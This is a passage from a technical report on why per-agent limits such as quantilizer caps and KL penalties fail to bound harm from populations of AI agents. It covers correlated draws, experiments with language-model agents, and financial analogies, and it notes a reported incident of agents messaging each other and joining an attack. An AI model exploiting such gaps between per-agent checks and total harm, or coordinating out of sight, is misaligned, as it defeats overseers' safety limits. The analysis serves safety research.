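Taylor pointed out that independent quantilization would not lead to this outcome. A quantilizer trading for profit would buy when it predicts that the price will rise, and those trades would encode a hostile program only by an extraordinary coincidence. But she argued that the additive assumption gives no protection against a system that does produce the pattern.

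However, a population can produce simpler harmful patterns without any coincidence. Suppose a hundred traders each independently buy or sell with equal probability, and the market crashes if they all sell at once. Random traders cause a crash with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If bad news leads a hundred 0.5-quantilizers to rank selling above buying, they all sell with certainty, because selling fills the top half of the base distribution. Each is only twice as likely to sell as a random trader, and none intends a crash.

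### An open question

Taylor's original constraint requires a policy to stay within the factor 1/q for every possible cost function, which rules out independent quantilization in the two games. The additive constraint is weak enough that the malicious trader satisfies it. Taylor asked whether a reasonable constraint between the two would allow independent quantilization, or something like it, but forbid the malicious trader.

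We can require a policy's expected harm to be at most 1/q times that of the base policy for every submodular harm, meaning every harm with diminishing increments. This test is stricter than the additive one, and independent quantilization still passes it, but it is only a partial answer because the malicious trader passes too. The trader makes each required trade with twice the base probability, so the coin argument applies with q = 1/2, and the trader's expected harm is at most twice that of random trading for any such harm.

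Limiting the number of actions required for a harm gives a similar result. If no harm ever requires more than k particular trades, independent quantilization stays within a factor of 1/qᵏ, and the malicious trader stays within a factor of 2ᵏ. This could be a useful guarantee if we have good evidence that k is small. That evidence would have to be about the world, since nothing in the agent's design keeps k small.

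An argument derived here also gives reason to doubt that any constraint of this form can do everything Taylor asked. A cost constraint compares only the probabilities of a policy's actions with those of the base distribution. If each minute's utility function happens to rank the required trade first, independent 0.5-quantilizers are certain to make the malicious sequence of trades. A constraint that allows independent quantilization for every possible series of utility functions must therefore allow that sequence. The innocent trader and the malicious one differ in why their utilities favour certain trades, and the probabilities don't reflect that difference. A full answer would need to restrict the utility functions as well, or accept something only similar to independent quantilization.

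No published work seems to have answered this question. The closest is Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, which varies the class of hidden effects that the designers consider possible. This is the right kind of approach, but his hidden effects are functions of a single action, so they can't represent harm that depends on a combination of actions.

### How KL divergence adds up

The KL penalties used to train language models have a similar problem with numbers. When agents choose independently, their probability ratios multiply, so the logarithms that the KL divergence averages add up:

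KL(population) = N · KL(one agent).

Cohen and colleagues use the related fact that a single model's KL divergence over its whole lifetime equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. In the delivery example, one quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 1.96 from human drivers, using natural logarithms, and a hundred independent quantilizers have a divergence of about 196.

A much smaller divergence is enough to cause trouble. Take an agent that raises its probability of using the shortcut from 0.01 to 0.1 and scales down all its other choices in proportion. Its KL divergence is

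0.1·log(0.1/0.01) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.144.

This agent would pass a divergence limit of 0.15 per agent. But a hundred of them have a total divergence of 14.4 and are about 7 million times as likely as human drivers to put ten vans on the street. A limit that looks strict for one agent therefore becomes looser for the population with every agent added. Multiplying one agent's divergence by N gives the exact total only if the agents choose independently.

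## Do copies of an AI system choose independently?

Most of the limits in the previous section assume that each agent makes its own random choice. The definition of a quantilizer doesn't guarantee this, because it specifies how often one agent takes each action but not where the randomness comes from. A computer usually calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so copies that start from the same seed draw the same numbers. Agents also act alike if a central server makes one draw and sends the resulting action to all of them.

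Suppose all hundred vans share one random draw. On one day in ten they all take the shortcut, and on the other nine days none do. Each van still takes it with probability 0.1, so each stays within the cap of γ/q. A firm that tested a single van would notice nothing unusual. But the load is now always 0 or 100, so it reaches any threshold from 1 to 100 with probability 0.1.

The table compares this case with independent draws and with a case in between, where the vans form ten groups of ten and each group shares a draw.

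| Vans needed for a jam | Independent draws | One draw per group of ten | One draw for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99997 | 0.651 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.549 | 0.651 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 0.264 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0016 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |

If a jam needs only ten vans, a single shared draw makes one less likely than independent draws do, because the vans' visits to the street all fall on the same few days. If a jam needs 15 or more vans, the shared draw makes one more likely, and the difference soon becomes very large.

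The limits from the previous section also stop applying. With one shared draw, the probability of a harm that needs all hundred vans rises from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 0.1. That is a factor of 10¹⁹⁹, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ when the draws are independent. The factor is so large because the human drivers chose independently and the quantilizers don't. If the human drivers had all taken the shortcut on the same days, one day in a hundred, the factor would be only 10.

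### Bias and correlation

Two things can cause too many agents to take the same action. A shared bias makes each agent more likely to take it, while correlation makes the agents take it at the same time without changing how often each one does.

For the congestion cost used earlier, where each of X users bears a cost of X, we can separate the two effects exactly:

E[X²] = (E[X])² + Var(X).

The average load depends only on the agents' individual probabilities, so correlation can affect only the variance. The total cost, which is the squared average load plus the variance, is 1 + 0.99 for a hundred human drivers. For a hundred independent quantilizers it is 100 + 9, about 55 times the human cost. If the quantilizers share one draw, it rises to 100 + 900, about 500 times the human cost.

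Weaker correlation matters too. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance when N agents each act with probability p and every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ:

Var(X) = N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ].

Among a hundred quantilizers, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9 and raises the total congestion cost from 109 to about 198. Among four agents, the same correlation multiplies the variance by only 1.3. A test with only a few agents can therefore easily miss a correlation that would do serious harm in a large population.

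The quantilizer's cap limits bias but not correlation, while giving every agent its own random draw removes the correlation without changing the bias. The remedy a population needs therefore depends on which problem its agents have.

Nobody seems to have tested whether copies of a quantilizer choose independently. The closest evidence comes from six papers published in 2026 about agents built on language models. One team at the University of Tokyo wrote four of them and a physics laboratory at George Washington University wrote the other two, so other groups still need to confirm the results. Most of the games they study are small and stylised, and the agents in them can't talk to each other. Agents outside such games sometimes can. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one incident had exchanged messages and that many of them had joined the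 same attack.

### Fifty agents on two roads

The experiment most like the delivery example is a traffic game by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Every day, each of 50 agents picks one of two identical roads to work. If n of the N commuters use a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and a road that everyone uses takes 100 minutes.

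Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with extended reasoning switched off. Before each choice, the agent read the rules, its own roads and travel times from the past five days, and a traffic broadcast. The prompt also asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The team tested four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 days for each:

| Broadcast | Median travel time, minutes | Average share choosing the road that was less crowded the day before |
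|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0.96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 | 0.69 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 0.54 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 0.04 |

If each of the 50 commuters had tossed a fair coin, the average trip would have taken 60.8 minutes, less than under any of the four broadcasts.

Without a broadcast, agents left whichever road had just been slow. Nearly all of them changed roads every day, so the crowding moved to the other road. In one run, a split of 29 to 21 became 2 to 48 the next day.

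With the warning, few agents ever switched roads. About 96% of them used the same road, and in explaining their choice they often said that other drivers would switch. At a split of 47 to 3, a commuter on the crowded road has a 95.2-minute trip and could cut it to 26.4 minutes by switching alone. The pattern still held when the team extended the runs to day 100.

Ezaki and colleagues also separated the cost of bias from the cost of variation. Let f be the share of agents who choose the road that was less crowded the day before. Then the mean travel time is

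60 + 160·[(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f].

Without a broadcast, bias accounted for 34.1 of the 34.2 minutes above the ideal 60. The crowd swung back and forth between the roads while following an almost constant rule. With yesterday's travel times, bias added about 6 minutes and variation about 5. With the tip alone, bias added 0.4 minutes and variation 4. Under the warning, the mean of f was 0.038, so by the same formula bias added about 34 minutes, nearly all of the excess.

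Independent random draws would therefore have barely helped the two worst populations. When each agent has only a 0.04 probability of taking the empty road, the other road will be crowded even if the agents choose independently.

The tip alone is a different case, because most of the excess came from variation. Independent choices would have caused only about 0.8 minutes of the excess instead of 4. By the variance formula above, that fivefold difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 between any two agents, as estimated here. The agents could become correlated without communicating, just by responding in similar ways to conditions that changed from day to day.

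Changing the broadcast could immediately reverse the bias. On day 31 of some runs, the team replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times. Between 96% and 100% of the agents then chose the road that had been nearly empty, and jammed it. After a few days, the average trip settled at 67 to 74 minutes.

Giving the agents different information also helped. In groups of 20, each agent received either the warning or yesterday's times. The average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. The warned agents avoided the emptier road and the others favoured it, so the two biases partly cancelled.

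The effect was weaker in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The warning also pushed these agents away from the emptier road, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. The time lost to bias rose by more than 10 minutes in both models, but a fall in variation offset much of the increase.

Reasoning improved results in one model and worsened them in another. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its average trip time under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, locked onto one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, even though five of those runs included only the tip. It never did so without reasoning.

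### When a shared input acts as a shared draw

Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies that read the same text can still give different answers. The Tokyo team used a second game to test how far this randomness spreads the copies' choices (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*). Each agent has one job to finish before a deadline and sends it to one of two computer servers. One server has broken down and recovered, but the shared status report still lists it as unavailable.

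In the most informative test, nine jobs and one round remain. The recovered server can process six jobs and the other server two. All nine agents read the same prompt, which includes a record that the recovered server has just completed a job. With perfect coordination, the group would complete eight jobs. If the agents chose independently, they would do best by each picking the recovered server with probability 0.74, which would complete 7.40 jobs on average.

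None of the five models did that well. Four of them sent nearly every job to the recovered server and completed about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88.

Bias again seems to be the cause. The team estimated how often agents gave each answer to a given prompt, then used those frequencies to predict how other groups would do if their members chose independently. In the 34 conditions where agents' choices varied, the predicted average differed from the actual one by only 0.056 jobs. Judging by the average result alone, agents with identical prompts behaved much like independent agents with the same lopsided probabilities.

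The team then added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others they received nine different numbers. The full set of prompts was the same in both arrangements, so only the way the team grouped them differed. These are the average numbers of jobs completed:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
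|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

This is close to a direct test of a shared draw. Agents running on Sol, an OpenAI model, chose the recovered server in 160 of 216 decisions when they shared a number and in 158 of 216 when they didn't. Their average behaviour hardly changed, but the groups with different numbers completed two more jobs. If nine agents made a single shared draw with Sol's probability of 0.74, they would complete

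0.74 × 6 + 0.26 × 2 ≈ 4.96 jobs

on average, as calculated here. Sol's groups were close to that figure when they shared a number and close to the independent figure of 7.40 when they didn't.

A private number helps only if the agent uses it. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the recovered server every time, whatever its number, and GPT-6 Luna nearly always did. Haiku spread its jobs when the prompt explicitly told it to use the smaller server if its number was below 0.22 and the recovered one otherwise. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Simply telling Haiku that nine agents were competing had no effect.

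Concentration also does no harm when the chosen option has enough capacity. In a version with only six jobs left, the recovered server could process them all, so the groups lost nothing by choosing the same server.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, studied how a number in a prompt comes to act as a random draw. They asked groups of four agents to keep the share of members who took part in an activity as close as possible to one third. Each prompt contained an irrelevant identifier, a long string of digits and letters like those software uses to label records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they converted the identifier to a fraction between 0 and 1 and took part if the fraction was below one third.

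When each agent had its own random identifier, this worked about as well as independent draws. When all four agents shared one identifier, their average participation rate was about the same, but 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about a fifth if the agents had chosen independently at those rates. The groups' average loss, measured by the squared distance from the one-third target, was more than three times what independent draws would give. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this problem.

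The shared identifier, rather than the shared prompt alone, caused the unanimity. When the team removed it, 39% of Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected from independent choices.

Identifiers can also give agents a shared bias when no two agents have the same one. One common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond share their leading digits. At present, those digits correspond to a very small fraction. Agents with such identifiers took part 95% of the time with Sol and 93% with Gemini, instead of a third of the time.

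Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of each other didn't solve the problem. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18% and 40%. Giving each agent a clearly labelled private random number was far more reliable. In all 768 decisions, agents built on Sol, Gemini and Luna took part if their number was below one third and stayed out otherwise.

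Even the format of a shared report can determine whether agents synchronize. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) places 17 agents at different points on a circle. At each step, an agent reads the others' positions and moves forward, moves back or stays. The prompt contains no instruction to gather.

Agents built on GPT-5.4 mini gathered in all 12 runs when they read the positions as a short numerical summary, and in none when they read a histogram, which lists how many others are in each part of the circle. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse when they took larger steps, gathering in all six runs with each of two histogram formats and in none with the summary. The summary omits some of the histogram's detail, so the information changed along with the format. Either way, a developer can't tell how strongly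 copies of a model will synchronise without also knowing what they will read.

### Does it help to mix different models?

If copies of one model tend to act alike, an obvious remedy is to use several models. The two papers from George Washington University are relevant to whether this would work, but neither settles it. Both use a version of the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. In each round, every agent decides whether to request one unit of a resource, and the system overloads if requests exceed capacity.

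Mori and Johnson ran 43 such games with groups of three or four agents. In the games with four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents that tossed fair coins would do so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs differed in other ways, such as the personalities they gave the agents, so size may not explain the gap between large and small models.

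Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to correlation between agents that reason alike, but some of their results fit a shared bias better. In groups of three with a capacity of one, agents whose prompts described them as optimistic overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, while cautious agents did so in 25%. By this report's calculation, a diversity score they report for the optimistic agents implies a typical correlation of only about 0.06. The score treats an agent that always makes a request as uncorrelated with the others, so it may understate how alike the agents were. But the result can be explained without any correlation, since three independent agents that each made a request with probability 0.8 would overload the system in about 90% of rounds.

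In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents and six small, old language models. Each model read how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A separate program turned that prediction into the agent's probability of making a request. Johnson found that diverse models and learning from rewards increased overloads when capacity was less than about half the number of agents, and reduced them when it was greater. He concluded that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should run the same simple software on every vehicle.

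That advice depends heavily on Johnson's benchmark for identical agents. The benchmark was a calculation for agents that toss independent coins, with exactly the right probability to match the capacity, rather than a group of copies that read the same data. When he modelled identical agents that learn from rewards, they could form herds of up to seven, and under scarcity they did worse than any other group. His results therefore favour independence and a well-chosen probability, but not necessarily identical agents.

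Johnson also tested agents that could sense each other's tendencies and form groups, typically of three, three and one. With a capacity of two, this reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points compared with diverse agents that learned but formed no groups. Johnson attributes the reduction to the size of the groups. If all seven agents act as one, their contribution to the variance can be as high as 7² = 49, but with separate groups it is at most 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. Ten separate draws similarly reduce the variance of the hundred vans' load from 900 to 90. Johnson programmed the grouping mechanism himself, so we can't tell from the experiment whether language models would form such groups on their own.

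Models from different companies may also be less diverse than they seem. When Ezaki and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol agreed with two Gemini models in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% for independent choices. Models that used different rules agreed less often. The team didn't test groups of different models, but a mixture of Sol and Gemini agents might act almost like copies of one model if they all read the same identifier.

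### How human groups compare

For the traffic experiment, Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online to play the two-road game in groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for shorter trips. Half the groups saw yesterday's travel times and half saw the tip with the warning. The average trip took 62.0 minutes with the travel times and 61.8 with the tip, about the same as if everyone had chosen a road by tossing a coin. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

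Some people consistently chose the road that had been less crowded, others consistently avoided it, and most people's habits changed little during the game. These habits nearly balanced out, so people overall chose the previously less crowded road 51% of the time. Among the GPT agents that received the warning, 98 out of 100 chose that road in fewer than a tenth of rounds.

The agents weren't built as quantilizers, but these figures let us compare them with one. Under the warning, people avoided the less crowded road with an average probability of 0.49 and the agents with a probability of 0.97, just under twice as high. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 and the human average as its base distribution could match the agents' probability without breaking its cap. Yet the average delay above the ideal 60 minutes was 1.8 minutes for the human groups and about 36 minutes for the agents, 20 times as long.

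The comparison is rough because the people and the agents played at different times, only the people received a bonus, and only the agents were asked in their prompt to think about how others would react.

In a further experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the warning. The participants knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many. The table gives average travel times in minutes:

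| GPT agents in a group of 20 | Whole group | People | Agents | Share of people choosing the less crowded road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 0.91 |

People increasingly took the road the agents avoided. They seem to have learned this from their own trips, since they tended to stay on a road after a fast day and leave it after a slow one. Many had little idea of the group's make-up. When a quarter of the players were agents, people guessed on average that 63% were.

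With ten agents, the people adjusted enough to keep the group's average close to the ideal, but the agents' trips took about nine minutes longer than the people's. With 15 agents, the difference was almost 37 minutes. On real journeys, the people who relied on an agent would have had the longer trips, and a city that looked only at the overall average could have missed the difference.

In all eight sets of groups the team compared, traffic was split less evenly between the roads as the number of agents rose. The statistical support is weaker than that consistency suggests, because the team recruited some sets at the same time, so they may not be independent. Regardless of the statistics, when all 15 agents choose the same road, the five people can't balance the traffic even if all five take the other road. With no people left to adjust, the average trip took about 96 minutes.

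## Where else have limits on single actors failed to limit the total?

Investment funds had worked under limits on their own risk for years before many of them cut their holdings in the same week of August 2007. One common limit caps Value-at-Risk, the loss a firm expects to exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. The firm estimates this figure from past price movements and sells some of its holdings if it gets too high. Lenders also limit a fund's leverage, the amount it holds for each dollar of its own capital.

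These limits work as intended if the firm's own sales don't move prices. That is nearly true of one small fund, but false when a hundred funds hold the same shares and all have to sell after the same loss.

### How obeying a limit can cause a loss

*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) measures leverage as the total of a fund's positions divided by its capital. A fund with $25 of capital that owns $100 of shares and has bet against another $100 of shares has leverage of 8 to 1. If it loses $1 on these positions, it loses 4% of its capital and must cut its positions by about 4% to get back to 8 to 1.

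Now suppose that whenever one fund cuts its positions by 1%, the effect on prices costs every fund with the same positions a further 0.002%. (This number is invented.) A single fund that cuts by 4% adds 0.008% to its own loss, which it can ignore. A hundred funds that each cut by 4% add 0.8%. That loss makes them all sell again, which adds 0.64%, and so on:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

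The original 1% loss becomes 5%, and each fund loses 20% of its capital instead of 4%, even though every fund did what its limit required. With 125 funds, the sum has no finite value, and the selling stops only when new buyers arrive or the funds have nothing left to sell.

If all hundred funds halved their leverage, each would hold half as much and would sell a smaller share of it after a loss. By the same calculation, the final loss would be 1.25%, or 2.5% of capital. But if only one fund halved its leverage, it would still lose nearly 10% of its capital in the crisis, and would earn half as much in ordinary times. Khandani and Lo compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each manager would gain by breaking an agreement to cut leverage.

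### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Quantitative hedge funds, which choose their trades by computer model, lost the most that week. Most of them bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect them. By the following week, newspapers were reporting that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% for the month.

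Since the funds kept their positions secret, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The table compares its returns with those of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

| Date | Strategy | Strategy at 8 to 1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
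| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The leveraged strategy lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days. The loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 volatility, and a model fitted to that year would have given it a probability near zero.

Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages, and that this moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their risk, by choice or because they had reached limits set by their lenders, which caused further losses on 9 August. Khandani and Lo call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

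The rebound on 10 August is good evidence for this account. If the underlying value of the shares had changed, prices would probably have stayed at their new levels. A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost only about 2% to 6%, depending on its daily adjustments. Funds that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

The models may not have been at fault. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and bets against those with even ones. If one large fund quickly closed its positions, all the other funds using the strategy would lose money too. Spreading a portfolio over hundreds of shares gives little protection if the other funds hold the same ones.

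The funds could not have learned of this risk from the historical record, because far more money was in the same trades by 2007 than in earlier years. Khandani and Lo found no sign of stress in the same simulated strategy in August 1998, when Russia's default caused extreme losses at other hedge funds. By 2007 the strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% to 0.13%, so a fund needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 to earn what 2 to 1 had earned in 1998. Like the delivery firm that studied its human drivers, a fund that relied on its past losses was measuring its risk at a lower level of crowding than it now faced.

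All this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's trades and could not tell whether the first sale was forced or voluntary. Their follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), also simulated a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy when others want to sell. The simulated market maker was profitable before and after that week but lost heavily during it. This suggests that real market makers withdrew their money from 8 August, leaving the market less able to absorb sales just as more funds were selling.

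### Rules for the whole system

Financial regulators use microprudential rules to keep each firm sound and macroprudential rules to keep the whole system stable. They added more macroprudential rules after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Under the international Basel III rules, for example, national authorities can require banks to hold extra capital when lending across the economy grows unusually fast, so the limit on one bank depends partly on what the others are doing.

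Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that these tools were designed for human failures and may not suit failures that arise from interactions between AI agents. They note that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. They also claim that correlated behaviour among humans, unlike that among AI agents, is always intentional. But in August 2007 the fund managers sold together without meaning to. AI agents may do this faster or more often than humans.

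### What happens in a fleet with a shared fault?

Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, have tried to put the system-level problem for AI agents into mathematics. In a preliminary monograph, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a fleet of agents built on the same underlying model. The harm done by agent k is

L_k = a_k·J + ξ_k.

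J is a shock common to the whole fleet, such as a faulty update. It has size M with probability p and is otherwise zero. Agent k's exposure to the shock is a_k, and these exposures average 1 across a large fleet. ξ_k is a separate harm, independent of the other agents'.

In their illustration M is 1, p is 0.03 and the separate harms average 0.15. As the fleet grows, the separate harms average out, but the shock does not. Harm per agent approaches 1.15 on the 3% of occasions when the shock occurs and 0.15 on the rest. The mean is 0.18. To measure bad occasions, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, which here is the average harm over the worst 5% of occasions:

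(0.03 × 1.15 + 0.02 × 0.15) / 0.05 = 0.75.

Adding more agents cannot bring this below 0.75. Without the common shock, it would fall to 0.15.

Unlike congestion, this harm is additive, so the per-action bound still limits the average harm across a population of quantilizers. But the bound doesn't prevent the harm from happening everywhere on the same day.

The second result lets agents respond to each other. Each agent now adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others, with λ at least 0 and less than 1. Averaging over the fleet gives

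average harm = (average exposure × J + average separate harm) / (1 − λ).

So mutual response multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − λ), the same formula as in the hundred-fund example, where λ was 0.8. With λ = 0.6, the factor is 2.5, and the expected shortfall rises from 0.75 to 1.875. Without a common shock, a constant λ raises the average harm of a large fleet but does not make the harm vary from one occasion to the next.

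A short calculation here shows that the outcome for quantilizers depends on whether λ changes. If quantilizers respond to each other exactly as humans do, the factor is the same for both populations and expected harm is still at most 1/q times the human level. But copying a harmful action is itself an action, so the cap allows a 0.1-quantilizer to do it up to ten times as often as a human. If each harmful action leads humans to take another 0.09 on average, the human λ is 0.09 and the factor is 1/0.91, or about 1.1. For quantilizers, λ could be 0.9 and the factor 10. If they also start with ten times as many harmful actions, their total would be 91 times the human one. If the human λ is 0.1, the cap allows the quantilizers' λ to reach 1, where the formula gives no finite limit.

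Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents can become correlated without sharing a model if they respond to each other more strongly under stress. Suppose λ is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 on 3% of occasions. Even with no common shock, the expected shortfall is then 0.292, compared with a mean of 0.173, and using a different model for every agent would not help. The funds of August 2007 may have behaved this way, since they forced each other to sell only after their losses became large.

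Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested the conjecture that AI agents defer to each other more under stress. They describe a related 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models followed their own private information in 61% to 97% of decisions in a trading game, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. This suggests a low λ. But models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when it was profitable, so an operator's instructions can change λ.

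The formulas also use illustrative parameters rather than estimates from real systems, and they assume a linear response, which rules out threshold harms like the one that grew by a factor of millions in the delivery example. Nor can a regulator infer the cause of harm from its total, because a common shock, contagion and mutual response can all produce the same totals. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that separating these causes requires a deliberate experiment, such as one that varies which agents can communicate, rather than more data.

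### Trials that vary the share treated

Economists who evaluate social programmes have developed experiments of this kind. A standard trial compares people who are offered a programme with others who go without it. This gives the programme's true effect only if one person's outcome does not depend on how many others take part, a condition statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption.

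Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 20 vacancies, and coaching makes a person twice as likely as an uncoached rival to get a job. Coaching creates no vacancies. If c people receive it, an uncoached person's chance of a job is 20/(100 + c), and a coached person's is twice that:

| People coached | Chance if coached | Chance if uncoached | People who find work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 20 |
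| 25 | 32% | 16% | 20 |
| 50 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20 |
| 75 | 22.9% | 11.4% | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | – | 20 |

A trial in any of the three mixed towns would find a benefit of 11 to 16 percentage points. Yet the programme doesn't raise total employment, because every job a coached person gains is one that somebody else loses. Researchers can see this only by comparing towns where different shares of people were coached.

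Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, studied a programme that helped young, educated people in France find work. They randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers to offer help in each of 235 labour markets (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly chose the individuals within each market.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) report in the working-paper version that, after eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those who were not. A standard trial could have ended there, with a result that favoured expansion. But the gains were temporary and seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help, especially where they competed mainly with other educated workers and where the labour market was weak. Overall, the programme seems to have had very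 little net benefit.

### Applying the design to AI agents

The per-action bound compares a quantilizer with a human in the same crowd, much as a standard trial compares people in the same town. The next table, calculated for this report, shows what the delivery firm would find if it replaced different numbers of its 100 human drivers with 0.1-quantilizers. As before, each user of the shortcut bears a cost equal to the number of users.

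| Quantilizers among 100 vans | Expected cost to a human driver | Expected cost to a quantilizer | Total expected cost | Probability of ten or more vans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | – | 1.99 | 0.000000076 |
| 25 | 0.042 | 0.415 | 13.6 | 0.0011 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.640 | 35.2 | 0.045 |
| 75 | 0.087 | 0.865 | 67.1 | 0.245 |
| 100 | – | 1.09 | 109 | 0.549 |

In every mixed group, a quantilizer's cost is just under ten times a human driver's, so each group on its own would seem to confirm the bound. The firm can see the 55-fold rise in the total only by comparing groups. It also needs more than two groups, because a straight line through the totals for 0 and 25 quantilizers would predict a cost of about 48 for a full fleet, less than half the true figure.

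Past records are a poor substitute for such a trial. A hundred human drivers put five or more vans on the shortcut only about once a year, so their records contain almost nothing about a load of ten vans. Busy days may also differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as the weather.

To run the French design with AI agents, a developer would need places that don't share the resource at risk, such as separate cities or groups of servers. It would randomly choose the share of tasks that agents get in each place, with 0% and 100% among the possible shares, and then randomly choose which tasks they get. The main outcome would be the total harm in each place, including harm to people who don't use agents. Ezaki and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they varied how many of 20 agents received the traffic warning.

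A trial with AI agents should also vary the total number of agents in some places, and not just their share, since a larger number alone can raise the harm. The agents should receive the same shared inputs as they would in real use, or the trial would miss any correlation those inputs cause.

### What such a trial cannot reach

Suppose ten vans are enough to jam the street. With 25 quantilizers and 75 human drivers, the chance of a jam is 0.0011 a day, so a 60-day trial on one street would probably produce none. The same trial on 47 separate streets, a fifth of 235, would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one.

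Testing more streets would not reveal the problem if the threshold were far above any load in the trial. Suppose a street jams only at 30 vans. A hundred quantilizers would reach that number about once in 100,000 years, so even a trial on 235 streets, with a hundred quantilizers on each, would almost certainly produce no jams. A thousand quantilizers on one street would send about a hundred vans and jam it every day.

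How much a trial without jams can guarantee depends on k, the largest number of agents that the harm needs. Suppose each agent in a planned fleet takes part in the trial with probability one half and behaves there as it would in the full fleet. Any k agents that would together cause the harm are then all in the trial with probability 1/2ᵏ. By the coin argument used earlier for threshold harm, the full fleet's probability of harm is at most 2ᵏ times the trial's. If the trial shows that its own probability of harm is at most 0.001, the limit for the full fleet is 0.032 when k is 5. When k is 10, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

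Separate places also give little protection against a fault in a model that all the agents share. A bad update could reach every city at once, so a trial in 235 cities would have no more chances to observe one than a trial in a single city. If such a fault had a 3% chance of occurring each month, there would be a 69% chance that it didn't occur during a year-long trial of any size. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the whole historical record may contain one fleet-wide event or none. Some resources can't be divided into separate places. The funds of August 2007 traded mainly in a single national stock market, so nobody could have varied the number of funds in just half of it.

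## Does it help to write the number of agents into the cost function?

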